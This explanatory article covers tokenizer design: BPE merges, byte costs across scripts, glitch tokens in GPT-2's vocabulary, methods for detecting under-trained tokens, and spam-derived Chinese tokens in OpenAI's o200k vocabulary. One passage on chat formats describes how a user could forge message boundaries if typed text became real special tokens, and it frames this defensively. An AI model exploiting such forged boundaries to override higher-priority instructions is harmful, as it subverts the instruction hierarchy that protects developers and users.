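# Tokenizer Design: Safety Failures, Unequal Costs Across Languages, and the Question of a Shared Standard

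## What a tokenizer does and how its vocabulary is made

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each token on a fixed list, called its vocabulary, is to come next. A token is a piece of text that may be a word, part of a word, or one or more bytes. The network does arithmetic, so a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with its number on the list. The tokenizer also turns the numbers that come out of the model back into text. Companies that sell access to models mostly charge by the token.

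Translation systems of the mid-2010s used whole words as their pieces, typically from a list of 30,000 to 50,000. A word that wasn't on the list had no number. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) points out that no list can keep up with German, whose speakers constantly coin compounds like *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage* (sewage treatment plant). Single letters need only a tiny list and cover every word, but they turn a page of text into several times as many pieces, and the model has to do a round of computation for each one. Pieces of words are a compromise between the two. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) accepts that reasoning but argues that developers now reuse old tokenizers with little thought about whether they suit the job.

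### From characters to embeddings

The text "Hello world" has eleven characters, counting the space. Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's written characters, gives each one a code point: 72 for "H", 101 for "e", 32 for the space. UTF-8, the usual way of storing code points, writes them as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unaccented English letters and the space each take one byte, equal to their code point, so the text is eleven bytes long. The tokenizer of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, joins these bytes into two tokens, number 15496 for "Hello" and number 995 for " world", which includes the space.

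The model then looks up the tokens in a table, a step that *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) describes. The table has 50,257 rows, one per vocabulary entry, and the model fetches rows 15496 and 995. Each row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. From this point on, the model computes with only these two rows. Finally, a second table, with an entry for every token, turns the result into 50,257 scores. Software uses the scores to pick a token, and the tokenizer looks up that token's text.

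The number 995 doesn't encode the letters in "world", so a model has to learn spelling from texts that happen to reveal it, and it does so imperfectly. Karpathy and Turgutlu asked GPT-4 how many times the letter "l" occurs in ".DefaultCellStyle", a single token in its vocabulary. It answered three, but there are four. It also failed to reverse the string, but succeeded when they had it write out the characters one by one first, which turned the single token into many small ones.

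Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured this handicap in *One Byte, One Token* by converting Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to read single bytes. On CUTE, a set of English tests that mostly ask for manipulations of letters and words, the original model scored 75.2% and the byte version 84.0% when they answered immediately. When both could reason first, they scored 89.4% and 91.2%. Current models can therefore mostly work around hidden spelling, but doing so takes hundreds or thousands of tokens per question.

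UTF-8 uses one to four bytes per character, depending on its code point. Code points up to 127, which include the English alphabet, take one byte. Those up to 2,047 take two, those up to 65,535 take three, and the rest take four.

| Script | A letter | Code point | Its UTF-8 bytes | A greeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | a | 97 | 97 | hello: 5 bytes |
| Arabic | ب | 1576 | 216, 168 | سلام: 8 bytes |
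| Hindi | क | 2325 | 224, 164, 149 | नमस्ते: 18 bytes |
| Amharic | ሀ | 4608 | 225, 136, 128 | ሰላም: 9 bytes |

Bytes per letter are a rough guide to bytes per word. An Amharic character usually stands for a consonant together with its vowel, which keeps words short. Hindi writes most vowels inside a word as separate signs, and each sign takes three more bytes. A tokenizer that starts from bytes must therefore join more of them to form a whole word in Hindi than in English. This is one source of the token premium, the number of tokens for a text in a given language divided by the number for the same text in English.

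### Joining the most frequent pair

The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE). It began as a compression method in 1994, and Sennrich and his co-authors adapted it to split words. BPE starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece. Each joining rule is called a merge.

Suppose the training text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. These words use ten different letters, so the vocabulary starts with ten entries. The pair "e" + "s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest", and no other pair occurs more often.

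| Merge | Pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | | | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·e·s·t, w·i·d·e·s·t |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·es·t, w·i·d·es·t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo·w, lo·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |

The counts change as the merges proceed. At the start "w" + "e" is the runner-up with 8 occurrences, but six of those are in "newest", where the first merge takes the "e" away, and the count drops to 2. There are ties as well. "s" + "t" also occurs 9 times at the start, and the example follows the common convention of taking the pair that comes up first. With the other choice the vocabulary would contain "st" and not "es". (The code that Sennrich and colleagues published for this same corpus also puts a mark at the end of every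 word, so its third merge attaches that mark to "est".)

After four merges the vocabulary has 10 + 4 = 14 entries, and the corpus has shrunk from 79 pieces to 47. Eight more merges would turn each of the four words into a single token. The developer decides how many merges to run, which sets the size of the vocabulary.

The tokenizer splits new text into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them, without any further counting. The word "lowest" never occurs in the corpus, but the four merges reduce it to "low" + "est". A fixed vocabulary can therefore cover words that did not exist when it was made.

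The procedure adds entries but never removes them. "es" was merged into "est", and after that second merge no word in the corpus contains "es" as a separate piece. It keeps its number, and the model built on this vocabulary still has a row for it. The tokenizer would produce it for "does" (d·o·es), but if the model's training text had no such word, the row would get no useful training. Sennrich and colleagues found an example in real data. Their vocabulary included "safeguar", though every occurrence of it had been merged into "safeguard". The leftover piece never appeared in their test texts, and they treated it as a minor point.

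### Chunks, bytes and special tokens

Without extra rules, BPE also merges words with adjacent characters. OpenAI's researchers found that it produced separate entries for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", which wastes space in the vocabulary. They addressed this with pre-tokenization, a set of hand-written rules that split text into chunks before any merge applies. Merges cannot cross chunk boundaries. GPT-2's rules separate letters, digits and punctuation, and attach a space to the word after it, so "Hello world123" becomes "Hello", " world" and "123".

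These rules reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote them. GPT-2's rules list English contractions such as "'s" and "'ll" only in lower case, so the tokenizer splits "HOW'S" differently from "how's". The rules for digits matter more because they determine which digits of a long number can share a token.

Sennrich and colleagues began with characters, so a character absent from their training text had no number. Giving every Unicode character a number would take about 150,000 entries, and Unicode keeps growing. GPT-2's tokenizer starts instead from the 256 possible bytes. Text in any script can be stored as bytes, so the tokenizer can encode any character, though a rare one may take two, three or four tokens. The vocabulary can therefore contain fragments of characters. The byte 128, for instance, is not valid text by itself, and software normally displays it as the replacement character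 �.

The 256 bytes and 50,000 merges account for all but one of GPT-2's 50,257 entries. The last is a special token that marks the end of a document. Developers add special tokens by hand rather than through merges, and the tokenizer's code inserts their numbers directly. Chat systems depend on these tokens. In the format that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes, they mark where each message begins and ends. OpenAI trained the models to give a system message precedence over a developer's, and a developer's over a user's. A tokenizer that converted a user's typed characters into a real special token would let that user forge a boundary between messages. Karpathy and Turgutlu point out that an attacker may control a user's prompt, and that the tokenizer should treat any text in it that spells out a special token as ordinary characters.

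Developers may have good reason to build the vocabulary from different text than they later use to train the model. For example, adding Japanese to the tokenizer's sample produces more Japanese merges, which shorten Japanese sequences. But a string that is common in the tokenizer's sample can then be nearly absent from the training text. The token for that string is under-trained, meaning that its embedding stays close to its random starting values.

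### One text, many token sequences

In GPT-2's vocabulary "the" is token 1169, but the sequences 83, 258 ("t", "he") and 400, 68 ("th", "e") also decode to "the", as Vieira, Liu and colleagues show in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). Spelling the word letter by letter gives a fourth sequence. A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps, each of which can be cut or left alone, so there are up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to split it, depending on which pieces the vocabulary contains. The number is therefore astronomical for a text as long as a paragraph.

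The tokenizer always returns the same one of these possible splits, called the canonical tokenization. It may differ from the split a person would choose. For example, GPT-2 applies its merges in a fixed order, so it splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing" even though "Th" and "ing" are both in its vocabulary.

Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, describe a tokenizer as two functions: an encoder τ from texts to token sequences and a decoder κ from token sequences to texts. For a tokenizer like GPT-2's, κ(τ(*text*)) = *text* always holds. But decoding a token sequence and re-encoding the result may produce a different sequence. For example, 400, 68 becomes 1169. A sequence is canonical exactly when this process leaves it unchanged.

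A model trained in the usual way sees only canonical sequences, but it assigns every sequence some probability above zero and can take any of them as input. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks with the questions split at random into smaller pieces than usual. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. That is better than one might expect from models that have never seen such input, and it means they have learned something about what their tokens are made of. This ability emerges late in training, since versions of the models that had not been trained to follow instructions answered letter-by-letter input with garbled text, full of forms like "haviin".

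### Why the vocabulary stays, and what other sizes cost

If a developer gave GPT-2 a new vocabulary in which number 995 meant " river", the model would still fetch the row trained for " world" and process the text as if it contained that word. The later layers were also trained to work with the old rows. Developers routinely add a few special tokens, which takes only extra rows in the two tables and some further training. Replacing the whole vocabulary is harder. *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026) warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses things it had already learned. The Polish project tried to limit this by building each new row as a weighted mix of the old rows for similar tokens.

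Such methods now work fairly well. *TokAlign++* (2026) reports replacing Llama 3's vocabulary with that of Google's Gemma and recovering 96.46% of performance on average. But a swap takes more training and may leave the model slightly worse, so developers have a reason to save vocabulary changes for the next model.

The most drastic swap is to drop the merges altogether. Zhang and colleagues cut Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. They didn't need to create new rows, because the vocabulary already included the 256 single bytes. Each of the two tables shrank from 1.27 billion parameters to about 2 million. Retraining took 178.6 hours on eight H200 processors. They detected no loss on several tests, including one of competition mathematics, but the model lost about 4.5 points on a Chinese exam. The larger drawback is that sequences became roughly four times as long, because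 the old tokens had averaged 3.84 bytes in Chinese and 4.35 in English. As a result, the converted model wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed.

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte models and ordinary token models from scratch. The byte models predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, because their extra steps give them more computation per sentence, but worse than token models trained with the same amount of compute. Developers pay for training compute, so the second result helps explain why tokenizers have survived. Some designs shorten the sequence by grouping bytes into patches inside the model. *Bolmo* (2025) converts existing models to one such design and reports practical speeds.

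A larger vocabulary shortens sequences but enlarges the tables. Each table's size is the number of entries times the row length. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models that is 201,088 × 2,880, or about 579 million parameters, so the two tables together hold 1.16 billion. That is 5.5% of the smaller model's 20.9 billion parameters and 1% of the larger model's 116.8 billion. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this overhead negligible above 100 billion parameters, which is right on parameter count alone. But BPE merges the most frequent pairs first, so later entries tend to be rarer, and their rows get fewer corrections during training.

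## The GPT-2 vocabulary entries that models could not repeat

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found more than a hundred entries in GPT-2's vocabulary that OpenAI's models could not repeat when asked. Their post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), is named after the best-known entry. Researchers now call such entries glitch tokens, meaning tokens that make a model misread or garble its input, and most are under-trained.

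### An accident of clustering

Rumbelow and Watkins were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and were working on a separate problem, how to search for the prompt that makes a model most likely to produce a chosen word. The search works only if tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings. To examine this, they used the k-means algorithm to sort the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters. GPT-J is an open model from 2021 that other developers trained on different text, but with GPT-2's tokenizer. K-means puts every point in the cluster with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats.

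Most clusters made sense, but when the two looked up the token nearest to each centre, they kept getting the same odd strings, among them " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". These rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to. They lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, which puts them fairly near every cluster's centre. A typical GPT-J embedding is about 1.00 away from that average, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.06 away. Closeness to the average can't define the group, though, because Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, found the reverse in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, where the odd tokens are about 3.3 from the average and the mean distance is 1.84.

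Web searches for the strings turned up little, so they tried ChatGPT. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" back as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception". For most of the other strings, it stopped after the opening quotation mark. They then tried twelve wordings of "Please can you repeat back the string" on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and set it to always pick the highest-scoring token. It answered " guiActiveUn" with "You are a banana." Other replies included "I can't hear you", wrong words, long misspellings and occasional insults.

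To find the rest, they had the same model repeat every token in the vocabulary and discarded those it got right, which left a few thousand. They then had ChatGPT copy these out in lists of 50 and compared the copies with the originals, which cut the number to 374. Rumbelow and Watkins judged about 133 of them "truly weird". The others were pieces of ordinary words that the models completed, for example by turning "bsite" into "website". They admitted the line between the two groups was fuzzy.

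The follow-up post contains a better-controlled test. GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so Rumbelow and Watkins showed them three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string to copy.

| Model | 85 odd tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

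GPT-J copied all of the nonsense strings, although they were presumably absent from its training data too. The tokenizer splits a random string into short pieces that are common in other text, so the model has a well-trained embedding for each piece. But it encodes " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token, number 43453, so the model has no shorter pieces to use.

### Where the strings came from

Several of the strings are usernames from r/counting, a section of Reddit whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. Readers of Rumbelow and Watkins's first post recognised SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks and Adinida from the r/counting leaderboard. The token " davidjl" probably comes from another member, davidjl123. Willison attributes 163,477 posts to that member in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. The names may have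 entered OpenAI's sample through the comments themselves or through a copy of the leaderboard that one reader found on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Another reader had written TPPStreamerBot, a program that copied one person's chat messages from a Pokémon stream to Reddit. Tokens such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "inventoryQuantity" look like code from online shops, and a reader linked some of them to the site of a bridal-wear chain.

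*Glitch Token Catalog* traces many of the remaining strings through OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text. " UCHIJ" comes from "UCHIJAAAA", which fills crash reports from the game Minecraft. "cffffcc" is part of a colour code in World of Warcraft. "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" appears on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, and is six menu labels without spaces. Other tokens are long runs of "ÃÂ", a common sign of wrongly decoded text. The runs of 16 characters or more all came from archive.org, where a few old comments contain hundreds of thousands of these letters.

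These sources all repeat the same text many times. BPE counts how often a pair occurs, regardless of how many pages or authors it comes from, so a menu or username that one site prints many thousands of times can become a token as easily as an ordinary word. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) confirmed this for StarCoder2, an open model for programming whose developers published the tokenizer's sample. Several of its long tokens come from a single document that repeats a line of run-together placeholder Latin. Land and Bartolo suggest capping how much any one document can add to a pair's count.

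### Why training left these rows behind

The main explanation is that these strings were common in the tokenizer's sample but nearly absent from the models' training text. *Anomalous tokens might disproportionately affect complex language tasks* (2023) notes that developers often drop r/counting from training text as low quality. That would remove nearly every use of its members' usernames.

A token's absence from the training text affects the model's input and output tables differently. Training corrects a token's row in the input table only when that token appears in the text, so the row of an unused token keeps its random starting values unless the developers apply weight decay. Many do, and it shrinks the row towards zero by multiplying every number by slightly less than one at each training step.

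The output table gets corrections at every step. After reading a text, the model has computed a list of numbers h, and the score of token i is the dot product of h with that token's output row, uᵢ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Software converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. In its simplest form, training then changes each output row by

Δuᵢ = η (yᵢ − pᵢ) h

where η is a small step size and yᵢ is 1 for the token that came next in the text and 0 for all others. Suppose the vocabulary has an entry that never comes next. Its yᵢ is always 0, so each step subtracts a small multiple of h from its row. Over millions of steps the row comes to point away from the average h, which gives the token a very low score in almost any context. All unused tokens get much the same pushes, and their output rows end up pointing in similar directions.

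The model therefore fails to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" for two reasons. The token's input row carries no useful information, and the model has learned never to output the token, even when the right answer is to copy it.

GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, an arrangement called tied embeddings. An unused token's row therefore does move, but only in ways that keep the token out of the output, and the model uses the same distorted row for input. A reader commenting on the first post argued that this explains much of the odd geometry in GPT-2. The reader also believed that GPT-3 had separate tables, citing someone who had worked on it.

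*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023) adds a geometric reason why models never output some tokens. If a token's row is a weighted average of other rows, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. An average cannot exceed its largest input, so for any h, some other token scores at least as high. In a test of random directions, 510 tokens never scored highest, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 84 others from the list of 133. In a control set of 50,257 random rows, every row scored highest at least 16 times. The result doesn't explain the other 48 tokens on the list or how the rows got where they are.

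Outsiders have to test the idea of mismatched texts on OpenWebText because OpenAI has not released GPT-2's training text. The *Glitch Token Catalog* checked every vocabulary entry against OpenWebText's 20,610 files and found that the rarest entries overlap heavily with Rumbelow and Watkins's list. "cffffcc" occurs in none of the files and "ÛÛ" in three. But ".[", which is also on their list, occurs in 20,604, so rarity can't explain every case. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, by the same author as the catalog, doubts that filtering removed most of these strings from GPT-2's training text.

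That doubt may be justified for GPT-2 but not for later models that use its tokenizer. When Land and Bartolo tested " SolidGoldMagikarp", it failed in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The developers of GPT-J and Phi-2 had reused GPT-2's tokenizer but trained their models on their own text.

### Fragments left over from merging

BPE can also produce under-trained tokens even when the tokenizer's sample matches the training text perfectly, because pieces like "safeguar" are left over from building longer tokens. Usernames and run-together code leave whole chains of these pieces.

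| Fragment | Number | Longer token | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| " TheNitrome" | 42,089 | " TheNitromeFan" | 42,090 |
| "InstoreAndOnline" | 40,241 | "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" | 40,242 |
| "GoldMagikarp" | 42,202 | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 43,453 |
| " practition" | 17,629 | " practitioners" | 24,068 |

GPT-2's token numbers follow the order of the merges, and *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* uses this to spot likely fragments without access to the model or its training text. If " TheNitrome" occurred N times in the sample when BPE created it, and BPE then merged M of those occurrences into " TheNitromeFan", the fragment keeps N − M occurrences. BPE always merges the most frequent pair, and after 42,000 merges the counts fall very slowly from one merge to the next. Consecutive merges therefore have almost the same count, so N − M is close to zero.

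A fragment can still be rare when the gap is wide. " practition" has two longer relatives, " practitioners" at 24,068 and " practitioner" at 32,110, and the tokenizer uses one of them in nearly every place where " practition" could appear. " practition" itself occurs 13 times in OpenWebText, mostly in misspellings, broken lines and the rare word "practitioning". "GoldMagikarp" still has one use, because the tokenizer produces it when no space comes before the username.

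A mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's training text seems to produce more under-trained tokens than leftover fragments do. The developers of GPT-NeoX, another open model, built its tokenizer from the same text they used to train the model. Land and Bartolo found very few under-trained tokens in it, and most of those were fragments, such as "FFIRMED" and " affidav".

### Garbled output and early guesses

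The experiments showed that models failed to repeat certain tokens and produced evasive, garbled or unrelated text instead. Some people read more into the output. In the comments on the first post, one of its authors wrote that it was hard not to treat the phenomenon as an object of psychological study, and that the tokens seemed to be "triggering" GPT-3. Much of this interest focused on " petertodd", the name of a Bitcoin developer, because that token drew some of the most sinister replies.

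Greg Maxwell, another Bitcoin developer whose username is a token, offered a more mundane guess. He and Todd had been harassed on Reddit, and he wondered whether OpenAI had noticed an early model defaming them and filtered out text that mentioned them. Nobody has confirmed this.

Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of many thousands of replies from davinci-instruct-beta contained " newcom", a piece of "newcomer" that the models could repeat without trouble. To explain this, they suggested that the token might hold a privileged position among GPT-3's embeddings, but they couldn't check because OpenAI had not published those embeddings.

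The tokens probably did not carry hidden meanings. A reader of the first post asked ChatGPT "What is 龍喚士?", using a glitch token from a Japanese mobile game, and ChatGPT replied that the question lacked information. When the reader asked it to repeat the original question, it gave "What is?", as if the token had been a blank. *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) collects posts of 2 February 2023 reporting that text-davinci-003 reliably answered " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute" and text-davinci-002 with "disperse". If both models had learned a meaning for the string, their answers would probably agree. On this reading, an insult is just one plausible way to continue a conversation with a missing word.

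Still, some of the embeddings may have received a little training. ChatGPT sometimes returned numbers when given the r/counting usernames, and a reader suggested that the usernames had appeared a few times in its training data, surrounded by numbers. That would fit the response "182" for " TheNitromeFan". It fits the responses for " Smartstocks" less well, which were "Followers" at first and "406" a couple of weeks later.

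By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT had stopped failing on these tokens, apparently because OpenAI had changed it. But GPT-4 still turned " davidjl" into strings like "jndl" and "JDL" when Willison wrote about it later that year.

### Finding under-trained tokens automatically

Rumbelow and Watkins had to prompt models tens of thousands of times and sort the results partly by eye. Land and Bartolo, researchers at the AI company Cohere, replaced this process by first checking the model's tables and then prompting only for the most suspicious tokens.

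They begin with the tokenizer, setting aside tokens that contain only part of a character and tokens that no text can produce, because neither kind works in the written prompts used in the later test. To find tokens that no text can produce, they decode each token and encode the result again. If this gives a different token number, the token is unreachable.

Next they rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their rows look. If the model has separate input and output tables, they use the length, or norm, of each token's input row, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Untrained rows stay short or shrink towards zero, so the shortest rows are the most suspicious.

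This doesn't work for models with a single table, because the output corrections keep moving the unused rows. Land and Bartolo look at direction instead. They collect k tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later or bytes that never occur in UTF-8, and average their output rows:

ū = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ) / k

They then compute each token's cosine distance from this average:

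Cᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · ū) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖ū‖)

The double bars stand for the norm. The distance is 0 if two rows point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. If ū were (6, 8), a row (3, 4) would have distance 0 despite being half as long, and a row (4, −3) would have distance 1. A small distance suggests that a row is unused, since unused rows all drift in a similar direction.

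The last step is a repetition test on the top 2% of the ranking. Land and Bartolo wrote three prompts to make it as easy as possible for the model to produce the candidate token. One describes a device that copies its input exactly and shows about twenty examples of it doing so. In another, an assistant is asked what the candidate means, after an example in which the answer starts by repeating the string. The third repeats the candidate over and over. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and the researchers record the highest probability it assigns to the candidate at any point. If that probability is below 1% for all three prompts, they count the token as confirmed.

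They checked the method on OLMo v1.7, an open model with seven billion parameters, because they could get counts of how often each token occurs in its training data. All their indicators tracked these counts closely, and not just for the rarest tokens. They then ran the repetition test on the whole usable vocabulary of 49,575 tokens and confirmed 191 failures. The top 2% of candidates, 993 tokens, included 175 of these, so testing only that shortlist would have found 92% of the failures. Outside it, only 16 of 48,582 tokens failed, or about one in 3,000.

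Comparing 175 with 191 tests only the shortlist, because both figures rely on the same prompts and the same 1% threshold. The training counts are the more independent evidence that the method finds tokens that hardly appear in the model's training data.

Across the models they examined, Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 5% to 50% of the candidates, or 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. In a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, that is roughly 50 to 500 tokens. The shortlist limits the result to about 2% of the vocabulary, and some models come close enough to that limit to suggest an undercount. In Google's Gemma 2B, 3,161 of 5,117 candidates failed, and more failing tokens may well rank below the shortlist.

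The 1% threshold is also strict. A token passes the test if the model usually garbles it but occasionally gets it right, and it can pass if the model copies it in these very repetitive prompts but misreads it in an ordinary sentence. A token can also fail wrongly, for example when a model keeps translating a foreign word into English instead of copying it.

The ranking also depends on how the developers trained the model. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so its unused input rows did not shrink, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output rows instead. They tested only BPE tokenizers, and they note that other kinds may leave fewer fragments.

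Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the tables of their main models private, so researchers cannot apply the ranking to them. For those models, Land and Bartolo took suspicious strings from related open models or from the published tokenizer, put them in a list of "passwords" in Python code, and asked the model to return the code with every password unchanged. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o got many of them wrong. Newer models with other vocabularies have also made such errors. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) reports that GPT-5, when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", replied with a Malayalam word for "people".

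## Spam and untrained entries in OpenAI's 200,000-token vocabulary

GPT-5 uses a vocabulary called o200k, which has roughly 200,000 entries. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, partly to represent text in languages other than English with fewer tokens. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, posted the vocabulary's 100 longest Chinese tokens online. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were phrases people use in everyday conversation, and the others came from gambling and pornography. The longest, at about ten characters, means "free Japanese porn video to watch".

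### Spam that BPE counted

The vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not have this problem. Its longest Chinese tokens are ordinary terms such as "life cycles". The longest Hindi and Bengali tokens in o200k are also ordinary terms, such as "Prime Minister" and "university". Deedy Das, an investor who used to work on Google Search, suspects that websites in those languages are mostly news and attract few spammers.

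Operators of gambling and pornography sites plant Chinese advertising phrases on other people's unrelated web pages so that search engines will index them. Google had indexed a page on a US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese porn site whose name appears in at least five o200k tokens. BPE counts every copy of a phrase, even when one site repeats it many times. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined a Chinese news site in mC4, a public collection of web text. Most of its content was normal, but the beginning and end were full of spam, including 67 copies of a lottery phrase that is also an o200k token.

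Zhang and colleagues had six experts label every o200k token with more than two Chinese characters, over 1,600 in all. The experts judged 773 of them (46.6%) to be polluted: 459 about gambling, 219 about sex, 47 about online video, 14 about unofficial game servers and 34 that were just odd. The paper defines pollution broadly, as anything "undesirable, uncommon, or useless", which includes phrases like "watch online". The conference version of the paper puts pornography and gambling together at more than 23% of the long tokens, compared with more than 40% in the earlier version. Even 23% is far above the rates the team's automatic classifier found in other vocabularies: 1% of the long Chinese tokens in Qwen's, 0.17% in DeepSeek's and none in GPT-4's.

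The team then asked ten OpenAI models to repeat and explain these phrases, along with normal Chinese tokens for comparison. Five of the ten are shown here.

| Model | Repeats normal | Repeats polluted | Explains normal | Explains polluted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% | 88.0% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.1% | 60.3% | 81.8% | 47.9% |
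| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 46.2% |
| o4-mini | 92.6% | 36.8% | 91.4% | 39.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest model in the table and the only one with the old vocabulary, repeats all of the spam phrases, so the phrases themselves are not hard to copy. Its tokenizer splits them into short, common pieces. The newer models fail because they receive each phrase as a single token that they were barely trained on.

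### How deleted text leaves its mark

Sander Land, whose method for finding under-trained tokens appeared the same month, gave MIT Technology Review the likely reason. Developers usually build the vocabulary early, then spend months improving the model and its training text, filtering out more spam as they go.

By then, a deleted phrase already has its token. The same mismatch between the tokenizer's sample and the model's training text probably explains " SolidGoldMagikarp". Cleaning the training text can therefore make a token behave worse, because the model would have learned the phrase from the uncleaned text. Land's remedy is to apply the same filters to the tokenizer's sample.

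It follows that a vocabulary is direct evidence only about the text that the developer gave to BPE. Zhang and colleagues go further and estimate how much spam GPT-4o's training data contained. Their method relies on the fact that BPE creates tokens in roughly descending order of frequency. They built vocabularies from open text collections and fitted a curve

F(i) = eᵃ · iᵇ

where i is a token's number, F(i) is how often it occurs, and b is negative because later tokens are rarer. They tried this on mC4 and estimated that 3.13% of its Chinese text was polluted. The true figure was 2.14%.

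For GPT-4o, the researchers used token 185,946, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress. They concluded that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training text. To check this, they mixed such pages into the Pile, an open text collection, at that rate and built a new vocabulary. Her name became token 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The check concerns only the text used for BPE, so the result would be the same if OpenAI had deleted all those pages before training the model.

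The paper also reports that the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite word for "hello", token 188,633. Most of that difference seems to come from the name's length, because the paper's formula multiplies each token's count by its size in bytes. The name takes 15 bytes and the greeting takes 6, a ratio of 2.5. The two token numbers are only 1.4% apart, so BPE probably counted the two strings about equally often, which is still strange for an actress's name and a greeting.

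### What the gpt-oss weights revealed

In August 2025 OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, whose embedding tables anyone can inspect. Their vocabulary is o200k with extra tokens for the chat format. OpenAI had filtered the models' training text for harmful content, especially hazardous biology. Lennart Finke had found that GPT-5 could not repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". In September he used the gpt-oss embeddings to study which vocabulary entries OpenAI had trained.

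In Finke's histogram of the norms of all the embedding rows, about 936 rows (0.47% of the vocabulary) form a separate cluster around a norm of 2, while the longest rows exceed 200. The short rows almost certainly belong to tokens that never occurred in training. Most are placeholders that OpenAI reserved for later use, and others are single bytes such as those from 245 to 255, which never occur in valid UTF-8. These tokens are nearly harmless because ordinary text produces neither kind.

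Token 20,373 differs from the rest of the cluster. It consists of the bytes 190, 179, 233, 151 and 168. Finke suggested that it mixes two Chinese encodings and means "border gate". A simpler explanation is that these are the last five of the six bytes of 澳门, the Chinese name of Macau. BPE would have made the fragment as a step towards the full name, after which it was no longer needed, as with "safeguar".

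The spam phrases are outside the cluster. Among tokens with characters from outside the English keyboard, Abkhaz words and Chinese spam have the longest rows, with norms of roughly 195 to 214. The longest English rows are only somewhat longer, at 246.7 for " accordingly" and 243.7 for " code". Many of the top English tokens are common in reasoning and programming. Finke guessed that OpenAI finished with reinforcement learning on code, which rewards a model for correct programs, while weight decay slightly shrank the rows of other tokens. He also considered that reasoning words might get unusually large corrections. A reader objected that many things affect a norm and that only further experiments could separate them.

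Finke could not explain why the spam rows are so long. But a token that never appeared in the training text would have a short row, as the placeholders do, so at least some of these phrases got past OpenAI's filters and into the training text of gpt-oss.

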